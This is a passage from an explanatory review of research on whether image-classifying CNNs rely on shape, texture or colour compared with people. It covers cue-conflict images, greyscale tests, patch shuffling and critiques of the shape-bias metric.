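Ge and colleagues chose three sets of ImageNet classes that they expected to depend mainly on shape (12 classes), texture (14) or colour (17). They also asked 109 people to name objects from the same kinds of images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

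| Classes expected to depend on | Shape network | Texture network | Colour network | People, shape | People, texture | People, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90 | 84 | 71 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| Texture | 64 | 81 | 65 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 11.1 |
| Colour | 70 | 73 | 82 | 32.3 | 19.7 | 46.5 |

In every row, the expected cue was the most useful for both networks and people. Their results with the other cues differed a good deal, although Ge and colleagues describe human performance as quite similar to that of the networks. From colour alone, the network correctly named 71% of the objects in the shape classes, and people named 17%. The comparison favours the networks, which had trained on about 800 images per class, while people saw two examples of each.

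The colour images also contain texture information, because phase scrambling preserves the balance of coarse and fine detail and the main directions of that detail. Ge and colleagues got worse results when they used simple colour histograms instead.

To divide the credit among the cues, they calculated how much a small change in each number from a pathway would change the probability of the chosen class. For colour, the contribution is

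S_c = max(Σ (∂p/∂V_c) × V_c, 0)

where p is the probability of the class and V_c stands for the numbers that the colour network passes on. Dividing by the total for all three cues gives a percentage. Colour contributed most overall on CUB-200, the bird dataset on which Singh and colleagues measured such a large loss, but species varied widely. Colour accounted for 99% of the evidence for the Kentucky warbler, texture for 73% of the evidence for the American pipit, and shape for 45% of the evidence for Bewick's wren.

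On iLab-20M, a dataset of vehicles, recognising boats depended mostly on shape and recognising military vehicles mostly on colour, because the dataset's military vehicles are always green. A classifier that relied on green would probably fail on military vehicles painted for the desert, so colour would be a shortcut here. Ge and colleagues had removed the background, so the result for boats does not show whether a network would rely more on the water than on the hull.

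A cue can also be informative without being necessary. On the shape classes, colour alone gave 71% accuracy, and all three cues together gave 95%. Without colour, accuracy fell only to 89%, because shape and texture supplied most of the same information. These results come from a classifier with three separate pathways, and an ordinary CNN may rely on the cues differently.

### Bars in the colours of the scene

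King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, changed colours in only part of the image by laying evenly spaced bars over 80 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. The bars were black, a main colour of the object or a main colour of the scene around it. Bars in the scene's colours partly camouflage the object, so one might expect them to impair recognition most.

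The colour of the bars had a small effect on people's accuracy. The 165 participants saw a photograph with bars across it for 150 milliseconds, then an intact one, and decided whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right in 87.4% of trials with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. Only the difference between black and scene-coloured bars was statistically significant.

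Older CNNs, including ResNet and VGG, showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black bars and best with scene-coloured ones, whether the bars were horizontal, vertical or diagonal. King and colleagues suggest that the scene's colours help these networks classify the object, which fits the evidence that CNNs use backgrounds.

Another possible reason is that black bars create strong edges across the whole picture, while bars in the scene's colours blend in and may disturb the network less. Some of King and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. For 18 photographs that a ResNet-101 always classified correctly, they compared the regions that mattered most to its answer with and without bars. About 70% of the important pixels stayed the same with scene-coloured bars, but only 58% with black ones. A test could use bars in the colours of a different scene, matched for contrast. If the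 CNNs did as well with those as with bars in the scene's own colours, low contrast would be the better explanation.

### Why greyscale tests can mislead

Greyscale conversion is the most common of these tests, but it removes only part of what colour contributes, because brightness stays. Suppose a sky pixel has red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 230, a grass pixel has 90, 180 and 100, and a dark water pixel has 30, 70 and 110. Their brightness values are 144, 144 and 63, so conversion makes the sky and grass identical despite their very different hues, and leaves the two blues far apart.

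Brightness can reveal a good deal about colour. Nadler and colleagues ran their wavelet method on greyscale copies of the colorgrams, and it still grouped them by their original colours better than a vision transformer did with the colour versions. A classifier that does well on greyscale images may therefore be using the remaining light and dark areas much as it used colour.

A large loss of accuracy is also ambiguous, because greyscale images are unfamiliar to a network trained in colour. For example, a filter that subtracts red from blue gives 230 − 100 = 130 for the sky pixel above, but 0 for any grey pixel. Later layers then receive a combination of responses that may never have occurred in training, and the network may make mistakes even where shape and texture would be enough to classify the image.

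Familiarity with altered colours can greatly improve a network's accuracy on wrongly coloured images. In one method, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on photographs with randomly switched colour channels and other colour changes, and then on normal photographs. It classified 69.9% of wrongly coloured birds correctly, compared with 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. It classified only 45.4% of greyscale birds correctly. A network can learn to cope with switched channels because they keep all the differences between colours, whereas greyscale permanently removes some of them. Greyscale images may also still have been less familiar.

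Kihara and colleagues likewise found that part of the accuracy lost without colour depends on training. They trained a second ResNet-34 on the same colour photographs, but also trained it to match the outputs of a network that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness but not colour. The second network was less accurate than the ordinary one in colour, at 69.7%, but more accurate in greyscale, at 64.6%. Removing colour lowered its accuracy by 5 points, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary network.

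Retraining a network entirely in greyscale tests whether the task itself needs colour. In *What's color got to do with it?* (2023), a study of face recognition, colour gave deeper networks no consistent advantage over greyscale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained in colour scores 80% in colour and 65% in greyscale, and that a network trained in greyscale scores 77% in greyscale. The colour-trained network loses 15 points when colour is removed, but the task itself requires colour for only about 3 of them. Researchers need both comparisons because a network may rely heavily on a cue that it could have done without.

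A network that loses little accuracy when colour is removed or changed may still have learned to link objects with colours. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested five image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, on greyscale copies of original and recoloured photographs. Simple classifiers trained on those numbers could hardly identify the colour that an object had been given, but they could identify its usual colour well above the baseline. For a banana recoloured blue, for instance, the usual colour would be yellow. The encoders evidently inferred the usual colour from other features of the greyscale image. They included vision transformers such as ViT-MAE and Swin-V2, so the result may not apply to ordinary CNNs.

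## Images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

Removing colour from a photograph preserves shape and texture, which normally indicate the same class. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues made these cues conflict by combining one object's shape with another's texture. CNNs tend to classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people tend to identify it as a cat. Many researchers have since described CNNs as biased towards texture, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the images combine the two cues.

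### Silhouettes and line drawings

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. Five categories are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and six are other manufactured objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They first removed cues from the photographs by making greyscale copies, solid black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so for these they used pictures of many similar objects together, such as bottles.

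CNNs and people recognised almost all the photographs and textures, and did just as well in greyscale. The networks' success in colour was guaranteed, because the researchers had replaced any photograph or texture that one of their four networks got wrong. The CNNs were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings.

The CNNs may have failed on silhouettes and line drawings because they need texture. These images also look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so, as with greyscale images, the failure may have been partly due to unfamiliarity. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer to make images that looked more natural and contained both shape and texture cues.

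### How style transfer combines two images

Style transfer extends the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues, which matches an image's Gram matrices to those of a source. In 2016 they added a second target. The new image must also produce nearly the same responses as another photograph, position by position, in one of the network's later layers. Leaving out constant factors, the quantity to minimise is

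L = a × Σ_ik (F_ik − P_ik)² + b × L_texture

Here F_ik is the response of filter i at position k to the new image, and P_ik is its response to the photograph that supplies the shape. L_texture is the difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and those of the image that supplies the texture, and a and b set the balance between matching the shape and matching the texture.

The earlier example with four positions shows why the two terms preserve different things. Reversing the order of the positions left the Gram entry at 5, so the texture term does not change. But the edge filter's responses change from 2, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 2, which adds (0−2)² + (1−0)² + (0−1)² + (2−0)² = 10 to the first sum. The first term therefore keeps contours in place while the texture term covers the picture with the new pattern.

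In the example of the cat and the elephant, a ResNet-50 gave the cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat, and the patch of elephant skin an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant. For the combined image, its top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%). All other classes, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining probability of about 0.1%.

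### People and CNNs on 1,280 conflicting images

The 160 photographs and 48 textures give 7,680 possible combinations, too many to show one person in a session. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, shape and texture come from the same category, so they analysed only the other 1,200.

Ten people saw the images in a laboratory. In each trial, a small square marked where to look for 300 milliseconds, the image appeared briefly, and a noise pattern then covered it for 200 milliseconds. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes for a fairer comparison with a CNN's single pass through its layers. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. (The paper's main text gives the image duration as 300 milliseconds and its appendix as 200, but only 200 fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds.)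 The instructions asked people to choose the category they saw and told them that no answer was right or wrong.

The measure of preference is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape, and N_texture is the number that match the texture. Suppose a network gives 180 shape answers, 620 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620) = 22.5%, which leaves out the 400 other answers.

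| | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Several other networks, including the much deeper ResNet-152, also classified the images by texture more often than by shape, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. But a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs reached a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture does not determine which cue a network uses more.

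Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether people had interpreted the task differently. Ten more people had to ignore the texture, and their answers were almost the same as those given under the neutral instructions. Another ten had to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find shape very hard to ignore, although some of the textures may also have been hard to recognise.

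### Golf-ball teapots and scrambled silhouettes

In an independent study, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouettes of 20 animals and 20 manufactured objects with the surface of something else, producing images such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's top prediction matched the shape in 5 of the 40 images and the texture in 4, so it usually matched neither. For instance, the network classified an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet.

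They also compared the probabilities that the network gave to the two labels. The texture label had the higher probability for 23 images and the shape label for 17, a difference that could easily arise by chance. But the shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects and only 3 of the 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later article from the same group, summarises the experiment as showing that the networks classified by texture, which is a stronger claim than these counts support.

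Baker and colleagues found clearer failures when they removed the natural texture. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 20 glass figurines and 40 outline drawings, and neither network's first answer was ever right. VGG-19's answers for the figurines were often other glass or metal objects, such as a water jug for a peacock. Its top five answers included "envelope" for 19 of the drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin black lines on white.

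With solid black silhouettes, by contrast, VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40 images, which would be nearly impossible without some information about shape. To find out what kind of shape information it used, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that the network recognised and rearranged their parts, keeping most of the local contours. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six. Ten people who saw each scrambled silhouette for one second recognised only 23%, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. In the opposite test, the researchers gave silhouettes a sawtooth edge, which disrupted the local contours but left the overall outline intact. People had no difficulty with these images, but the network could no longer classify them.

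Baker and colleagues conclude that CNNs have access to local shape but not to global shape. Six silhouettes are limited evidence for such a general claim, and the right label was on average 2.26 times as probable before scrambling as after, so the arrangement of parts may have had some effect. The sawtooth edges may also have misled the network because they were unfamiliar. Even so, the results fit those of Farahat and colleagues, whose networks combined small features into larger parts but showed no sign of using whole shapes. The results also suggest that some evidence for "texture bias" may instead show that CNNs rely more on local than on global information.

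### Texture that fills the background

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the new texture, including the originally white background, so the elephant skin extends far beyond the cat. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether such an imbalance between texture and shape affects the classifier's answer.

The first experiment used simple artificial images, to control how much of the picture each feature covered. The features were three shapes, three textures and four colours, drawn on a black background, and each class was defined by a pair of them. A ResNet-18 was trained on five such classes and then shown images that combined features from different classes. For example, if one class contained a plus sign and another a blue circle, the network's classification of an image with both showed which feature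 had more influence.

Features that covered more pixels tended to influence the classification more, whether they were shapes, textures or colours. When Wolff and Wolff made the largest features small and the smallest large, their relative influence reversed. A feature also had less influence if it varied more within its class, looked more like a feature of another class, or was missing from some of the training images.

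They then returned to the images of Geirhos and colleagues and changed only the object's size or the area around it. They tested the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 throughout. The last column of the table can be derived from the other two.

| Change to the images | Shape bias (%) | Answers that match shape or texture (% of images) | Shape answers (% of images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 65.8 | 14 |
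| Landscape as background | 55.2 | 58.8 | 32 |
| White background | 66.3 | 66.3 | 44 |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 57.1 | 50 |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 42.7 | 38 |

A white background was enough to turn the same network's strong preference for texture into a preference for shape. A landscape background also raised the shape bias above 50%, so the effect does not require an empty one. Wolff and Wolff explain the effect of object size by geometry. Shrinking an object to half its width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its area. However, shrinking also blurs fine detail, which would also weaken texture.

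The size of the change depends on the method. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, borrowed a procedure that psychologists use with children. They compared each image with one that shared only its shape and one that shared only its texture, and recorded which was closer to it in the network's second-to-last layer. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in about 2% of trials with the full background texture. As they faded the background to white, this rose to slightly more than half. Another ResNet-50, trained without labels using DINO, reached almost 100%.

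In this procedure, objects of the same shape lay in exactly the same place, so a network could match them by their overlapping pixels alone. Even an untrained ResNet-50 often chose the shape match. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions on white backgrounds, and all the models still chose shape more often than texture. The preference for shape was weaker with unfamiliar shapes and textures, and some models preferred texture when the objects were large.

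Doshi and colleagues point out that removing the background texture leaves the object unchanged, so it should barely affect a true measure of how well a network represents shape. Yet removing it raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images raised scores on the original test.

People saw the same textured backgrounds and still chose the shape, so the background does not explain the whole difference between people and CNNs. CNNs may be worse than people at separating an object from its surroundings. That would also matter for ordinary photographs, where sky or water can fill most of the image, as the elephant skin does in the picture of the cat.

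The human result may also have a weakness, because people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. Tartaglini and colleagues note that this could have encouraged them to choose the shape when they recognised both categories.

### Mixed cues and a misleading ratio

The texture images also contain colour and pieces of contour, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Elephant skin is grey as well as wrinkled, and a crowd of bottles contains many small bottle shapes. A classifier whose answer matches the "texture" may therefore be relying on texture, colour or contour.

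Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for such mixing in the results of many CNNs and vision transformers. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, the classes that networks recognised well by shape in the style-transferred images should also have been recognised well from silhouettes and line drawings. The classes matched reasonably well for line drawings but not for silhouettes, which suggests that style transfer preserves local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the transferred textures was also related to accuracy on the pure shape images, as one would expect if the textures carried some shape.

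Kim and colleagues also object to the formula for shape bias. A network that answers by shape on 8% of images and by texture on 2% scores 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. A network that answers by shape on 80% and by texture on 20% gets the same score, although it gives each kind of answer ten times as often. In Wolff and Wolff's results, for example, reducing the object from 50% to 25% of its size raised the shape bias slightly, from 87.7% to 89.1%, while the proportion of images answered by shape fell from 50% to 38%.

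Another problem is that the usual analysis considers only the ImageNet classes that belong to the 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, the analysis drops "rabbit" and counts "cat" as the answer. The network then appears to have recognised the cat, although its answer in normal use would have been "rabbit".

When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, the average CNN's first answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The shape bias formula excludes the other three quarters of the answers, which matched neither. The formula is still used. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, applies it to each category and reports the median.

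### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture cues in separate images. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each class has 300 photographs, for a total of 6,000.

The shape images show an object's outline and inner contours as white lines on black. These are the contours that remained after the object was isolated from its background and its surface was blurred. The texture images consist of rearranged patches of four sizes, cut from inside the object, away from its edges. Images that did not show the intended cue clearly were removed after inspection.

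Kim and colleagues compared the old and new images by asking 66 people to classify the new ones and 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the old ones. The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Images | People's accuracy (%) | Fleiss' kappa | Average CNN top-1 accuracy, all labels (%) |
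|---|---|---|---|
| Old, shape | 78 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Old, texture | 42 | 0.29 | 21 |
| New, shape | 99 | 0.98 | 46 |
| New, texture | 87 | 0.80 | 63 |

People could name the texture in fewer than half of the old images. In the original experiment, they may often have chosen the shape because they could not identify the texture, which would be another reason for their strong shape bias. It would also explain why people who had to name the texture still often chose the shape.

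The new measure uses the position of the right class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 labels. For the shape images it is

shape sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ_i 1/r_i

where N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the right label for image i. If the right label comes first, second, fourth and hundredth for four images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44, whereas top-1 accuracy would be 0.25. Texture sensitivity is the same calculation for the texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, so it is still a ratio, but readers can check both parts of it.

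The next table compares the results for several ImageNet-trained CNNs with their shape bias on the old images. Kim and colleagues calculated this shape bias in the usual way. The preferences follow from the published sensitivities.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, new images (%) | Shape bias, old images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7 | 7 |
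| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23 | 6 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39 | 26 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50 | 22 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 55 | 29 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 57 | 50 |

ResNet-50, which strongly favours texture on the old images, is about equally good with both cues on the new ones. BagNets still do much better with texture, as one would expect of networks that see only small patches. Across the CNNs, a larger receptive field went with higher shape sensitivity and lower texture sensitivity. Receptive fields are not the only possible cause, because these networks also differ in depth and overall accuracy. (AlexNet's score of 26% on the old images is well below the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues reported. The two groups may have used differently trained copies of the network.)

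Kim and colleagues conclude that accurate networks use both shape and texture. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, accuracy on ImageNet rose with sensitivity to shape and with sensitivity to texture. On the old images, more accurate networks had a stronger preference for texture when researchers varied the training of one architecture, but a stronger preference for shape when they varied the architecture. On the new images, more accurate networks had a stronger preference for shape in both comparisons.

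They also found cases where a rising shape bias on the old images was misleading. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny alterations designed to fool it, raised this bias more than methods meant to encourage the use of shape did. But on the new images, it did not make the networks generally better with either cue. Storing a network's numbers less precisely also raised the shape bias on the old images, but it damaged the network and lowered its sensitivity to both cues on the new images.

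The new test also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that it showed a greater shape preference after training that they expected to encourage shape. This check assumes that their expectations were right. The ratio can still be misleading. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR v2, a method that learns without labels, had a higher shape preference than the ordinary one (58% against 50%), but its shape sensitivity was only slightly higher, at 0.59. Most of the difference in preference came from its lower texture sensitivity (0.43 against 0.57).

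Kim and colleagues chose classes with a distinctive shape or texture, which partly explains why CNNs did so much better on the new images. When they used less distinctive classes, the expected increases in shape preference were no longer statistically significant. White contours on black are also as unlike photographs as the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues abandoned. CNNs can often recognise them, with an average accuracy of 46%, but unfamiliarity may still lower their scores for shape more than for texture.

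Part of the original finding survives these objections. On the new images, people were still better with shape than with texture (99% against 87%), while the average CNN was better with texture than with shape (63% against 46%). ImageNet-trained networks such as ResNet-50 also follow the texture when it covers the whole picture, whereas people see the shape. But a figure such as ResNet-50's 77.9% does not measure a general preference, because a white background alone can reverse the result. REFINED-BIAS cannot show which cue a network follows when the two conflict, because none of its images contains both. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so a network that follows texture in a conflict might still recognise most objects without texture.

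## Removing one cue at a time from ordinary images

Researchers can test whether a network needs a cue by removing it from ordinary photographs and counting how many the network still labels correctly. Burgert and colleagues did this for shape, texture and colour, and concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. A standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they shuffled small pieces of the image than when they smoothed its surfaces. However, the size of each loss also depends on how thoroughly the operation removes its cue and what else it damages.

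### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues distinguish a network's preference, which is the cue it follows when cues conflict, from its reliance, which is the accuracy it loses when a cue is missing. A network may follow a cue in a conflict because that cue is conspicuous in the image, even if the network would lose little accuracy without it.

Removing cues and putting them in conflict can give different results for the same network, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network's score for a class is 4 × shape evidence + 3 × texture evidence. An ordinary photograph of a cat supplies one unit of each, so "cat" scores 7, and the best wrong class scores 3.5. Without texture, "cat" scores 4 and the label is still right. Without shape, it scores 3 and the label is wrong, so the network relies more on shape. If the cat is instead given elephant skin that also fills the background,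 the skin covers twice the usual area and supplies two units of texture evidence. "Elephant" then scores 6 and "cat" only 4, so the network appears to rely more on texture.

### Shuffling, smoothing and recolouring

Burgert and colleagues used two operations to remove each cue. For shape, these were patch shuffling and patch rotation. Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. Burgert and colleagues treat a 3×3 grid as removing global shape and a 6×6 grid as removing local shape. On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and about 37 in the 6×6 grid. Patch rotation leaves each square in its place but turns it, so that contours no longer meet at the borders.

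For texture, they smoothed the image. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but gives less weight to neighbours of a different colour:

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the difference in colour, and σ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls as d grows. A similar factor for distance hardly varies at the settings used. With σ set to 170, a neighbour that differs by a total of 30 across the three colour channels has a weight of 0.98, and one that differs by 400 has a weight of 0.06. Small variations within a surface therefore average out, while strong edges largely survive. Gaussian blur, the alternative, ignores colour differences, so it softens the edges too.

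For colour, they either converted the image to greyscale or shuffled its red, green and blue channels, much as Singh and colleagues did to produce wrong colours.

Burgert and colleagues checked the shape and texture operations with four measurements. Two measure how much fine variation remains, and their average is the texture score. The other two compare the edges in the altered image with those at the same place in the original, and their average is the shape score. Both scores are 1 for an unaltered image.

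| Operation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Patch shuffling, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

These scores are less informative than they look. The formulas cap the texture measurements at 1, so they cannot reflect any fine detail that shuffling adds along the cuts. The shape score also depends on position. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved an image five pixels sideways, and the same shape measurements fell sharply although the object was intact. So a score of 0.18 after shuffling does not mean that 82% of the shape information is gone.

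### Retained accuracy of people and CNNs

The main experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 broad categories. Each photograph had five versions: the original, two shuffled versions (3×3 and 6×6), one smoothed with the bilateral filter and one in greyscale. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose from a list of written category names or answered "not clear". Using written names avoided the outline icons that may have encouraged shape answers in the original cue-conflict experiment.

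To score a network, Burgert and colleagues added up its probabilities for the ImageNet classes in each category. They counted the answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. If the dog breeds totalled 0.45, a photograph of a dog counted as a mistake even if every other category scored lower.

The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The "modern" ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer, with stronger data augmentation. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent CNN.

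| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |

The finer shuffling reduced performance most for both people and networks, but the standard ResNet-50 had a much larger drop than people did. Better training made the ResNet-50's drop considerably smaller without changing its architecture. However, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had elaborate training and did even worse than the standard ResNet-50, so such training does not reliably prevent the drop.

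Converting the images to greyscale had the smallest effect on every network in the table. Jiang and colleagues found the same for all ten networks they tested on a similar set of photographs, including five CNNs that retained 91% on average. As in the earlier greyscale tests, broad categories hide some of the loss.

The scoring rule affects the comparison with people, because the networks had to be more than 50% confident and people did not. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the category with the highest total, the standard ResNet-50 retained 36% without local shape, up from 28%, and 84% without texture, up from 80%. The order of the cues stayed the same, but the best CNN, ConvNeXtV2, now retained 75% without local shape, almost as much as people.

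### Photographs that a ResNet-50 found easy

Burgert and colleagues selected most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them, and added some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. The photographs chosen for high confidence may contain several strong cues, so a network could lose one and still give the right label.

They also ran the operations on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where this selection does not apply. The average class retained 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture evidently matters more than it appeared to in the main experiment, since the loss from smoothing rose from 20% to 38%. Part of this increase probably comes from the narrower classes, because two breeds of dog may differ mainly in their coats. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

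Zebras, corn, guacamole and stone walls were unusually easy to recognise after shuffling, while recognising stingrays, bath towels and boletes depended unusually heavily on texture. The average for "ImageNet-trained CNNs" therefore combines classes that the same network recognises in quite different ways.

### Unequal damage to shape and texture

The bilateral filter leaves about half of the measured texture, so a retained accuracy of 80% does not show that the network could do without texture, since it may have used what remained. Kim and colleagues likewise object that the method does not fully account for fine texture. Shuffling, by contrast, can destroy so much information that the result no longer depends on the network's preferences. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which used patch shuffling earlier, reports similar accuracy for all its networks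 on an 8×8 grid and attributes this largely to severe loss of information.

Jiang and colleagues tried to compare shape and texture at equal levels of damage. They described each image by simple wavelet features, which need no neural network, and projected these into a space chosen to separate the 16 categories. Their measure of separation is

J = S_B / S_W

S_B measures how far the category averages lie from the overall average, and S_W how far the images lie from their own category's average. The damage done by an operation is then

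SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If S_B is 600 and S_W is 200 for the original images, their ratio J is 3. If blurring changes S_B to 450 and S_W to 300, J falls to 1.5 and the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.5. A fair comparison would use a shape distortion that also has an SDI of about 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues removed texture with Gaussian blur. To disrupt shape, they used grid distortion, which bends and stretches the image, instead of shuffling. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

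However, the choice of operations seems to contribute at least as much to the reversal as matching the damage does. In a preliminary test with one setting per operation, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for instance, retained 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. Blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter does, but it also weakens contours, so some of the loss under blur may be a loss of shape. Distortion bends contours without cutting them, which probably harms a CNN's performance much less than shuffling does.

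A weakness of the SDI is that Jiang and colleagues chose its space using up to 512 dimensions and the same 800 images on which they then measured separation. With so many dimensions and so few images, the method can find directions that separate these particular photographs partly by chance. Almost any alteration would then lower J, whether or not it removed information about the category, and the size of this effect could differ between blur and distortion. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks, images and features they used.

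In both studies, CNNs lost accuracy when either cue was damaged, but the results do not establish which loss is larger. "Not biased towards texture" overstates the evidence if it means that texture matters little.

### False edges and severed parts

Shuffling also creates edges that belong to no object, and Farahat and colleagues point out that it damages the object's parts as well as their arrangement. As a control to test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel strips along its cuts and laid them over the unshuffled image. This added a similar grid of lines but left everything else in place.

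| Network | Grid | Retained with lines only (%) | Retained after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4×4 | 81 | 55 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 8×8 | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 8×8 | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8×8 | 91 | 35 |

Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines alone do not explain the losses. But for the standard ResNet-50 on the 8×8 grid, the lines lowered the score by 46 points and shuffling lowered it by 93, so false edges could account for up to half of the drop. The true share may be smaller, since the lines also interrupt real contours. The control did not include the 6×6 grid, on which the 28% figure is based.

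The lines account for only 9 points of ConvNeXtV2's loss, so most of it must have another cause. The network may tolerate the lines because it was trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and so exposes the network to straight, meaningless edges. Four of the eight CNNs that Burgert and colleagues tested used CutMix, according to their listed training settings. Those four retained 44 to 65% without local shape, while the other four retained 22 to 42%. The networks differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between the augmentations and the operations they used to remove cues may have influenced the results.

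Cutting affects small parts too. If an eye is 20 pixels wide and placed at random, the chance that no cut crosses it is about (55/75)² = 54% on the 3×3 grid and (17/37)² = 21% on the 6×6 grid. Each unit of a repeating texture has the same chance of being cut, but there are many copies, so some will survive. This may be why zebras and stone walls remain recognisable after shuffling.

### Local shape or texture

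Whether the 28% figure counts against texture bias depends partly on the definition of texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape. By their definition, a network that needs an intact eye or wheel relies on shape, but the Gram-matrix measure can count those parts as texture. In the cue-conflict images, a network that recognised the small bottles in the "bottle" texture by their outlines would also have given a "texture" answer.

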